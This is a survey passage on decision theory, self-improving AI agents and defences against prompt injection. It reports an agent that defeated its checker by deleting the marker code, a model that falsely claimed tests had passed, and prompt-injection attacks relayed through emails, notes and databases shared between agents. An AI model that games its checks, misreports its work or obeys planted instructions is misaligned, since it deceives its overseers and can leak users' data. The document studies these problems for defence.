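The new rule doesn't solve a problem that Sam Eisenstat devised and Demski published in 2019. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll underneath will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's formal system T is inconsistent. A safe crossing is worth 10, staying put 0, and being blown up −10. If T is consistent, as we may suppose, the troll never blows up the bridge.

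Consider an agent that favours crossing.

1. If T proves that the agent won't cross, it crosses. If T proves that it won't stay, it stays.
2. Otherwise, if T proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", it stays.
3. Otherwise it crosses.

Let P be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose that T proves P and that the agent crosses anyway. It can't have crossed under rule 3, because rule 2 would have stopped it first. So it crossed under rule 1, which means that T proved it wouldn't cross. T can also prove that rule 1 then makes the agent cross, so T is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that if P is provable, P is true. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and the agent doesn't cross.

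In the choice between $5 and $10, a spurious proof would have implied that the agent wouldn't take the $10, and the new rule relied on this. Here T proves that crossing would be a disaster, but it doesn't prove that the agent won't cross, because that would require T to rule out its own inconsistency.

In the agent's defense, P is more than vacuously true. Given its program, the agent would cross only if T were inconsistent, and then the troll would attack. But P is true only because the agent acts on it. A program that simply crosses gets 10, and whether T is consistent doesn't depend on which program the designer chooses.

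Demski and Garrabrant criticise similar reasoning in an agent that almost always goes left. It believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that much else would then go wrong. If this belief is why it always goes left, they argue, the agent has made a mistake. They think such puzzles show that we don't yet understand what it means to ask what would happen if an agent did something it won't do, though they don't expect real machines to get stuck over a $10 note.

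More practically, someone could exploit such a flaw. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) suggests that a highly capable system could have a lasting weakness that rarely matters in ordinary situations but leads to obviously bad choices in a situation set up by an adversary. Troll bridge fits this description, at least for agents that decide by proof.

### Language models as players

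Writing programs that can analyse each other has proved hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where each program received its opponent's source code, the top three ignored the code and played randomly. Language models can at least read unfamiliar code, so researchers have begun to test them in such games.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers checked the predictions by running the strategies. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent of the time after they replaced all the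 names in the code with meaningless ones. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices.

Errors of this size don't necessarily prevent cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates whenever a judge predicts that its opponent will cooperate, and the judge is right with probability q whether the opponent cooperates or defects. With Critch's payoffs, a cooperating opponent earns 2q on average, and a defecting one earns q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Cooperating earns more if q is above 75 percent. But unlike FairBot, the program would sometimes cooperate with a defector, and an opponent could write code to mislead the judge. The strategies in the test came from a public library, so nobody had designed them to fool a language model.

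Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs for two repeated games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. In each of 10 stages, both players saw the opponent's program from the previous stage, then wrote a program that played for 10 rounds. The researchers told some players only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. The plain score maximisers took over in the coin game, but either the honest or the deceptive players could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mix.

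These results provide little evidence about FairBot, because players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game by responding to earlier moves, without reading any code. The model's programs increasingly did this. They analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification, and they leave open whether code written by language models could be proved safe in a machine-checkable way.

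Glass's experiment is closer to a one-shot program game, though the strategies are short texts in English. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally with the other or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' strategies and applies the dictator's. Glass ran all 81 pairings of nine strategies, including each strategy with itself. The seven whose decisions depended on the other player's text all ranked above "always share" and "always take". Under his scoring, a player loses little by sharing, since receiving one share makes up for giving about five.

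The winner was Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it. FairBot's rule is almost the same, but it requires a proof that the other player would share. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, so analysis cannot determine which is right. Claude chose sharing, though the rule did not require it. Two FairBots, however, have to cooperate, because Löb's theorem shows that each can prove the other will share.

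Real players may know only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program probabilities for which program its opponent might be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, which used a fixed set of programs rather than language models, more information led to more cooperation. They treat this as a possible danger because if one AI system is meant to report another's misconduct, cooperation between them would be collusion. Designers might then prefer that the systems know less about each other.

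## The Darwin Gödel Machine: accepting self-modifications by test

FairBot and the Gödel machine act on proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that in practice most changes to an AI system can't be proved to be improvements. Their example is a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read, write and run code. Even a new testing tool that seems certain to help such an agent can confuse the model if the tool suits a different setup. Their machine therefore rewrites its own code and tests the result.

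### How the search works

The machine changes the Python code around a language model, including its tools and the order in which it does things. It doesn't change the model itself. The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. The machine then went through these steps 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
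2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. Its score is the share that it solves.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the machine discards it.

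An agent can enter the archive even if it is worse than its parent. The score only affects how often the machine picks it as a parent later. If an agent solves a fraction *a* of the tasks and already has *n* working children, its weight in the draw is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks but has no children gets 0.047, so the machine is almost as likely to pick it. This gives weak agents a chance to produce better descendants. In one run, two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score at first.

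The design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming tasks also gets better at changing itself, which is plausible because self-modification is a programming task.

### Scores and comparison runs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from Python projects, with tests that check whether a solution works. Polyglot contains smaller exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the machine with one part changed.

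| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| First agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference, since the machine hardly improved without it. Self-improvement accounts for only part of the full machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, because the score still rose by 19 points when the first agent made every modification. Three runs of the full machine on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Repeating the SWE-bench Verified run would have been expensive, since one run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

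These scores come from subsets of the benchmarks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7 percent, up from 14.2. Some of the drop from 38 percent is probably because the machine selected this agent for its score on 50 particular tasks.

Many of the improvements were generally useful. The machine gave its agents a tool for replacing specific text in a file, and had them attempt a task several times and choose the best attempt. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5 percent on that benchmark, compared with 19.0 percent for the first agent. The best agent also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which that run had not used. The best agent from the Polyglot run, which had used OpenAI's o3-mini, transferred less well. With either version of Claude, it beat the first agent on Polyglot by little more than one percentage point.

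The SWE-bench figures are now mainly of historical interest. According to the research group Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI stopped using that benchmark in February 2026 after auditing it. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that of 138 problems models often failed, at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. Both faults would have affected the first agent as well as its descendants, so they cast more doubt on the score of 50 percent than on the improvement.

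### The variant that defeated its check

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried the machine on a different problem. When given very long input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. A checker then searched the model's own text for these markers. If it found any, the model had imitated a tool call. Agents scored higher for avoiding this and for using tools properly, up to a maximum of 2.

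After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another had scored 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The checker gave it the maximum score because it found no markers, although the model could still invent results.

This resembles Cohen's virus V′, which evaded a check for a known first line by changing that line. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's search favours whatever gets a high score. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured log format. The agents couldn't see the checker's code in this experiment. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when they could, so hiding the code helped but didn't prevent it. Recording tool calls outside the code that the agent could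 edit might have been a better precaution.

A *proxy score* is a score that a checker uses in place of the property that matters. Here the proxy was the absence of markers, and the property was that the model didn't invent tool results. The main experiments also had a possible weakness: o1's input included the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements, so an agent could have scored well by storing the answers. The researchers looked through the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

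### Gödel Agent and later systems

Xunjian Yin and colleagues published Gödel Agent in 2024, the year before the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent modifies itself by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program in memory while it runs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that it lacks the Darwin Gödel Machine's open-ended search, in which a change can be worth keeping even if it doesn't help immediately. They also note that the tasks used to judge such systems don't always require the skills needed for self-modification.

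The Darwin Gödel Machine has a larger fixed part than Schmidhuber's design, where a rewrite could replace all the software. Its agents can't change how the machine picks parents or maintains the archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left these parts fixed to save computing time, but they see no reason in principle why an agent couldn't edit them.

Later systems changed different parts of the process. Live-SWE-agent (2025) modifies its own tools while working on a problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants), so an agent with a poor score can look promising if its descendants do well. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes that agents share their experience. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that Hyperagents (2026) makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. This leaves less of the system fixed,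 but someone still has to decide what counts as an improvement.

### No checker recognises every improvement

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic checker could make this decision perfectly. They give each program p a true score, J(p), which is 1 if p stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A program q improves on p if J(q) > J(p).

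No total checker is both sound and complete for improvements. The proof is a diagonal argument like Cohen's. If p scores 0, the checker is wrong about a program q that outputs 0 if the checker approves q as a replacement for p, and 1 if the checker rejects q.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are classical and that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They see their contribution as a precise model of self-improvement with a checker, along with results about searching and repeated changes. They also verified their three main theorems in Lean.

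A searcher receives the code of a program that lists possible replacements for p. It must return an improvement if the list contains one, and otherwise report that it found nothing. Moser and colleagues prove that no total searcher can always do this, even though it doesn't have to judge every item on the list. Their proof uses a list whose first program runs the searcher and does the opposite of what the searcher's choice would require.

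A shorter argument starts with a searcher given a list that contains q followed by endless copies of p. A copy of p can't be an improvement on p, so a perfect searcher would return q if q is an improvement and nothing if it isn't. Such a searcher would be a perfect checker, which can't exist. So the result about searching follows easily from the first theorem, although Moser and colleagues present it as going beyond Rice's theorem.

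A checker that requires proofs, like the Gödel machine's, can be sound and total, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements. Proving that q improves on p requires proving that p scores 0. If p scores 0 because it runs forever, there may be no proof of this.

### Randomness, secrecy and human judgement

Suppose a checker may toss coins and only has to be right with probability at least two thirds. If it always finishes, only finitely many sequences of tosses are possible for any pair of programs. An ordinary program could therefore run the checker on every sequence and take the more common answer. That program would be a perfect checker that doesn't need coins, so the original checker can't exist either.

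A program that defeats the checker exists even if the checker is secret, as with Cohen's virus detector. An agent may also learn to predict the checker by observing which changes it accepts. If the checker's behaviour depends on what it has seen before, each state it can reach has some program that defeats the checker there.

The theorems don't apply to a checker that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always finishes. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on judgement from outside the automated loop. They don't show that people would recognise every improvement, and I doubt people would, since a reviewer can easily miss a mistake in thousands of lines of code.

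### Time limits and drift

Time limits restore the guarantee, but only for a proxy score. Suppose a program gets a point only if it outputs 1 within T steps. If the number of proposals and the time to generate each one are also limited, a searcher can test them all and return the first with a higher proxy score than the current program, or report that there is none. Judging a program by what it does within a time limit fixed in advance is *bounded evaluation*.

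The program from the diagonal argument is no longer a problem. To do the opposite of what the searcher decides, it would have to run the searcher, which takes more than T steps because it runs programs for up to T steps each. The program therefore runs out of time and gets no point.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's proxy score can go up while its true score goes down, even if the checker is never wrong about the proxy. The diagonal argument is a lesser problem because this machine also has time limits and a finite number of rounds.

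Moser and colleagues give an example of this that works for any even number of tasks. Suppose there are six, numbered 0 to 5. The true score is the number of tasks a program eventually solves, and the proxy score is the number it solves within T steps. The machine starts with the program p₀ and makes three changes.

| Program | Solves in time | Solves too late | Fails | Proxy score | True score |
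|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | None | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 0, 1, 2 | None | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

Each change makes the program solve one task faster and stop solving another. A checker that is sound and complete for the proxy score accepts all three changes, because a slow solution and a failure get the same proxy score. The proxy score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. No program in the example refers to itself or is designed to fool the checker.

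The example assumes that a slow solution is as good as a fast one. If users can't wait longer than T steps, p₃ is better for them than p₀. When slow solutions matter, Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit. If the limit were long enough, p₀ would score 6 and p₃ would score 3, so the loss would be obvious. An archive would help because it would still contain p₀, but the machine would have to retest p₀ instead of relying on its old score of 0.

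### How many mistakes can a self-improving system afford?

A checker might be acceptable even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a system that changes its own numerical parameters in a series of steps. Let δₙ be the probability that the checker accepts an unsafe change at step n, and let tₙ be the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

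- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, so the total risk is limited.
- t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite, so the system doesn't stop accepting safe changes.

The first condition holds, for example, if δₙ = 0.1/n², since the total is then about 0.16.

The main impossibility result is about classifiers, which measure some features of a change and predict whether it is safe. It assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that no set of features is found only among safe changes. Under some further conditions,

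tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. A classifier that becomes stricter about unsafe changes therefore has to reject more safe ones too. If β is 2/3 and δₙ is 0.1/n², then tₙ is at most a constant divided by n^(4/3). These probabilities have a finite sum, so the second condition fails. Scrivens proves this whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as a constant divided by nᵖ, for some p greater than 1.

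The impossibility result is considerably limited, however, because the two conditions are not always incompatible. If δₙ falls more slowly, like 1/(n(ln n)²), the total risk is still finite, and Scrivens concedes that the best possible classifier may meet both conditions.

A separate result for a finite number of steps may be more useful. Suppose the measurements for safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the total risk over a million steps is 1, the values of tₙ add up to at most about 87. A checker that accepted half of the safe changes and no unsafe ones would have a total of 500,000 over the same steps.

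Scrivens describes a checker that never accepts an unsafe change. It starts with parameters θ₀ that someone has verified as safe, with a safety margin m. Suppose moving the parameters by a distance d changes the relevant behaviour by at most L × d. The checker then accepts new parameters only if they are less than m/L from θ₀, which keeps the change in behaviour below m. For example, if m is 10 and L is 2, it accepts any parameters less than 5 from θ₀.

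Scrivens concludes that self-improving systems need verification instead of classification. But a classifier could also use a change's distance from θ₀ as a feature. The checker avoids the impossibility result because no change within the permitted distance is unsafe, so the overlap assumption doesn't hold there. A feature that guarantees safety helps whether we call the checker that uses it a verifier or a classifier.

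The permitted region also stays centred on θ₀, so the system never gets further than m/L from where it began. The checker can still go on accepting changes forever, which satisfies the second condition. Scrivens refers to experiments that link several regions together, and each new centre would need its own safety margin.

Scrivens tested the checker on GPT-2, a small language model, by changing 147,456 added parameters. A change counted as safe if it didn't double the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. This criterion is easy to test but isn't a good measure of whether a model is dangerous. All 50 random changes within the permitted distance were safe, but that sample alone can't rule out an unsafe rate of several percent, so the guarantee depends on L.

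Scrivens estimated L from samples and multiplied the estimate by 5 to be careful, which gave 0.168. With a margin of 16.31, the formula would allow a distance of about 97, but the experiment limited it to 2.53. Of 100 changes beyond that limit, 8 were unsafe. If any of those 8 was less than 97 away, L was too low, and the formula without the extra limit would have accepted an unsafe change. Scrivens also derived values of L mathematically, which avoids this problem but allows much less change. For a model the size of Qwen-7B, it allowed only about two training steps.

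These results assume that parameters can change by arbitrarily small amounts. They don't apply directly to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits code.

### Safety failures that persist

A program can drift while its tests stay the same, and it can become unsafe because the conditions around it change after it passes them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with programs that decide whether to carry out requests, such as to use a tool or publish something with a user's consent. Language models repeatedly rewrote the programs, usually to make them cheaper to run. The researchers recorded what each program did and checked that it carried out permitted requests and refused forbidden ones.

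For example, a program might check a user's permission before every action. To save time, a language model changes the program to store the result until the version number of the user's access token changes. This works until the service lets users delegate permissions. Someone can then withdraw a permission without changing the version number, and the faster program keeps acting on the withdrawn permission.

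In one experiment, three language models each produced 24 series of rewrites. The programs had to pass every test available at the time. After four generations, the researchers introduced a new dependency like the one above. Of the 24 programs from GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted requests, while those from Qwen3 Coder still worked. The original programs also still worked because they had never relied on the shortcut.

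The researchers then varied when the system used new tests instead of old results. It could apply the new tests to the parent for the next rewrite, the program it was about to run, or both.

| New tests for the parent | New tests for the running program | Unsafe programs out of 72 | Unsafe on separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22 | 23 |
| Yes | No | 22 | 23 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

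Testing only the parent didn't help, because the system kept running an unsafe program whose old score was good. The separate tests combined events in new ways and revealed some failures that the usual tests had missed.

Another experiment managed its archives with code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, a similar system. With old scores, 22 of 48 archives still had an unsafe program in first place after 100 rewrites, even though each of them also contained a correct one. When the researchers updated the scores and continued to 60 rewrites, all 48 systems chose programs that passed the usual tests, but 3 of those programs were unsafe on the separate tests. Old scores weren't a problem in the Darwin Gödel Machine's own experiments because the benchmark tasks stayed the same.

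A system also needs a rule for what to do when its present program is unsafe and the checker rejects every proposed replacement. If it keeps the present program until it finds a better one, it will go on running a program known to be unsafe. In runs starting from 42 failed programs, this situation arose 6 times with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Returning to the original program restored safety every time.

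Giving the language model better code to start from also helped. Three other models tried to repair 42 failed programs over six generations. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the current version, compared with only 1 when they edited the original. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired its programs from either version.

Rewriting was still beneficial with these precautions. In the largest experiment, systems that always used the full set of tests finished with correct programs that needed on average over 43 percent less computation to run than the originals, as did systems that could return to any earlier program that passed the current tests. These savings don't account for the computation used in testing, which may exceed them if a program runs only a few times.

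Zhang, Wang and colleagues started with correct programs, wrote the safety rules themselves and assumed that their tests were right. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with an agent that failed four fifths of its tasks, so returning to the original wouldn't have helped much. Even a correct original isn't always safe to return to. In one experiment, the researchers changed the safety rules so that every stored program failed, and the system had to stop acting until a new program passed.

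## CaMeL: checking a language-model agent's tool calls before they run

An agent that never rewrites its own code can still do harm with its tools, and an outsider can cause this by leaving text where the agent will read it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives the example of an email containing instructions for an assistant to forward all of its owner's mail to a third party. Willison coined the term *prompt injection* for such attacks in 2022.

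The attack works because a language model receives everything, including the user's request and the email the agent has just opened, as one sequence of text and generates its output from all of it. In von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, the controller determined when to treat the tape as instructions and when to treat it as data. A language model has no such controller. Developers can train it to ignore instructions in emails, but this only makes it less likely to follow them.

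Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o against these attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat, and 949 attack tests. Without any defence, 57.7 percent of the attacks succeeded. Marking outside text as untrusted reduced the rate to 41.7 percent, and repeating the user's request reduced it to 27.8 percent.

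### A planner, a reader and an interpreter

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a defense against prompt injection that doesn't rely on a model to resist the attack. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which one model plans and acts while another reads untrusted text, and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues describe how it works in *CaMeLoT* (2026).

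1. The planner, a language model, receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. From these alone it writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which contains every tool call the agent may make.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a tool returns some text, the interpreter stores it in a variable, and the planner never sees it.
3. If the program needs a fact from that text, it calls the reader. This is a language model without tools, which returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
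4. The interpreter labels every value with its *sources* (where it came from) and its *readers* (who may see it). A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

The interpreter can also ask the user to confirm a doubtful action, as the news site TechSpot reported.

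### Sending a document to an address in the notes

Suppose a user writes, "Send budget.xlsx to Bob. His address is in Monday's meeting notes." The planner might produce this program, slightly simplified:

```
notes = read_file("monday-notes.txt")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
budget = read_file("budget.xlsx")
send_email(address, "Here is the budget.", budget)
```

After the first line runs, the interpreter labels the notes as coming from a file that several people can edit. The address inherits this label. The budget's label lists the user and Bob as permitted readers, because the user has already shared the file with Bob. Suppose the email policy accepts any address the user typed, and accepts other addresses only if they belong to permitted readers of the attachment. Bob's address passes, and the email goes out.

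Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes with an instruction to delete every file. The reader may try to follow it, but it has no tools and can only return an address. The planner wrote the program before the reader opened the notes, so the program has no step that deletes files.

A cleverer attacker would replace Bob's address in the notes with their own. The program stays the same, and the reader correctly returns the address it finds. Separating the two models doesn't stop this attack, but the labels do. They show that the address came from the notes and that the attacker isn't permitted to read the budget, so the policy denies the call.

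The policy cannot determine which address is really Bob's. If the user hadn't yet shared the file with him, the policy would deny the correct address too. Like the bacteria that check their DNA for methyl groups, the interpreter relies on a label, which leads to some false rejections.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the main guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The agent can only follow paths in a program that the planner wrote from trusted text, whatever the untrusted text contains. The interpreter stops at each tool call and examines the actual values, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do, and Rice's theorem is not an obstacle. The guarantee assumes that the interpreter has no bugs and that the labels are right.

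An attacker can still influence which path the agent takes. If the user asks the agent to email a client only if the notes mention a delay, anyone who can edit the notes can trigger the email by adding a mention of one. An attacker can also plant false statements in a document, and the model that reads it will include them in the summary the user requested. CaMeL also does not correct a planner that misunderstands the request.

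The labels have no effect unless someone writes policies that use them. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote policies for AgentDojo, but a company that used CaMeL would have to decide for each of its tools which sources to trust and who may receive which data. The interpreter enforces these decisions but does not check whether they are sensible.

Such a policy also applies to only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. The agent breaks this rule by leaving out a call, so checking each call separately can't catch it. Their extension of CaMeL, CaMeLoT, therefore checks the planner's whole program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a finite set of states, and a model checker then examines every possible path through them. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives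 that path as a counterexample and tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT assumes a loop may repeat any number of times, so it covers every real run but may reject some safe programs.

In a test with seven faulty security plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had designed most of the faults so that CaMeL's policies couldn't catch them. Unlike CaMeL, CaMeLoT can't use facts that appear only at run time, such as who has access to a file. It could reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies written for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

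### Tasks completed, attacks stopped and added cost

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL with GPT-4o completed 53.6 percent of AgentDojo's tasks and that no attack succeeded. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who couldn't fully reproduce these results, measured 83.0 percent for GPT-4o without a defence. When attacks were present, however, CaMeL completed more tasks than the undefended agent (54.5 percent versus 50.0 percent), probably because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions often abandons its user's task.

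CaMeL also needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The increase in output can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that input rose from 1.8 to 3.0 million tokens and output from about 13,000 to 456,000. The defended runs allowed five attempts per task, which may explain part of the increase.

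Later tests also found that CaMeL stops attacks but fails to complete many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that this version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and CaMeL completed 49. In 22 of the 48 failures, the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted. Most of the other 26 were false rejections by the policies.

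Planning without seeing the data is difficult even when no policy blocks a tool call. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output without seeing its format, so testers had to add descriptions of the output formats. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all policies and tested five models on AssetOpsBench, where a main agent delegates professional tasks to specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so it may continue to shrink as models improve.

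The zero attack rate is weaker evidence of CaMeL's security than it seems. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reached zero on AgentDojo with a simple filter, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs, and their agent completed 74.1 percent of the tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. The attack rate is only a proxy for security, and a better attack might get past the filter. CaMeL's design is stronger evidence than its score, because its planner never reads the attack.

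### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a way to attack a group of agents that all use CaMeL. A user asks the main agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. A database agent fetches the information, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The main agent's program sends a notification agent the message "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary. The notification agent's planner treats the whole message as its user's request, so it writes a program that also sends the email.

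Each agent followed its own program, but the planted text changed from data to instructions when one agent passed it to another. In the repaired version, multi-CaMeL, an agent sends its instruction and its data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on AgentDojo, with the tools divided among several agents. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded.

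| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that got past the individual agents did so by passing from one agent to another. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks tailored to the target model have succeeded against every leading model tested.

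### Policies with a proof

Writing policies by hand is slow, and the code may contain mistakes. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy and a verifier proves that the policy meets a specification.

1. Someone describes a rule in ordinary language, such as which hospital staff may see which patient data.
2. A language model writes a policy function and a list of formal conditions that it must satisfy.
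3. The system looks for ambiguities in the rule and asks the user about them. If no user is available, a model chooses the most plausible reading.
4. The system generates test cases and has the model correct the policy until it passes them.
5. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that whenever the conditions for running the policy hold, its result meets the conditions on the output. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise the code or the conditions.
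6. The finished policy checks each action before the agent carries it out.

Miculicich and colleagues tried several responses to a violation. The system can end the whole task, block only the violating action, or tell the agent which rule it broke and ask for a new plan.

As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the policy's author, here a language model. But the model also wrote the conditions. Suppose a hospital wants to keep nurses from seeing billing data, and the model leaves out one of the databases that contain it. The policy meets its conditions, so Nagini completes the proof, even though a nurse can still get the data.

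The policy also depends on unverified information at run time. It needs arguments such as the user's role and the data requested, and VeriGuard uses a language model to extract these from the agent's records. If the model extracts the wrong role, a correct policy can approve an action it should block. CaMeL's interpreter avoids this step because it takes the arguments directly from the tool call.

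### Guaranteed safe AI

CaMeL and VeriGuard check whether an action follows a rule, but not how the action will affect the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose systems that would also check the effects. Such a system has a *world model*, which describes how the AI and its surroundings may behave; a *safety specification*, which defines acceptable outcomes; and a *verifier*, which must establish that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee is quantitative and might, for instance, limit the probability of an accident.

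Suppose an AI that manages a power grid proposes to switch off a line for repairs. The remaining line can carry 100 megawatts, and the specification forbids overloading it. According to the world model, demand on that line will be between 60 and 95 megawatts, so the verifier approves.

The world model may be wrong. If a heatwave raises demand to 110 megawatts, the line overloads even though the proof was valid. The Gödel machine had the same problem when it deleted its proof searcher because of a false axiom about a lever. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that sound abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct.

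Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model only has to cover the effects that matter for the specification, and that where possible it should include more possibilities than can occur. With a range of 60 to 120 megawatts, the verifier would have blocked switching off the line. This works like the ranges in the eBPF verifier and has the same drawback, since the wider range also blocks repairs on days when they would be safe. It also helps only with dangers that the modellers thought of. They might widen the range for demand but forget that heat reduces what the line can carry.

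Another reply is to measure a model's error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites evidence that an agent can learn a world model with a measurable error and proposes that the agent keep correcting the model as it acts. A verifier could then include the error as a safety margin, though an error measured in normal weather may understate the error in a heatwave.

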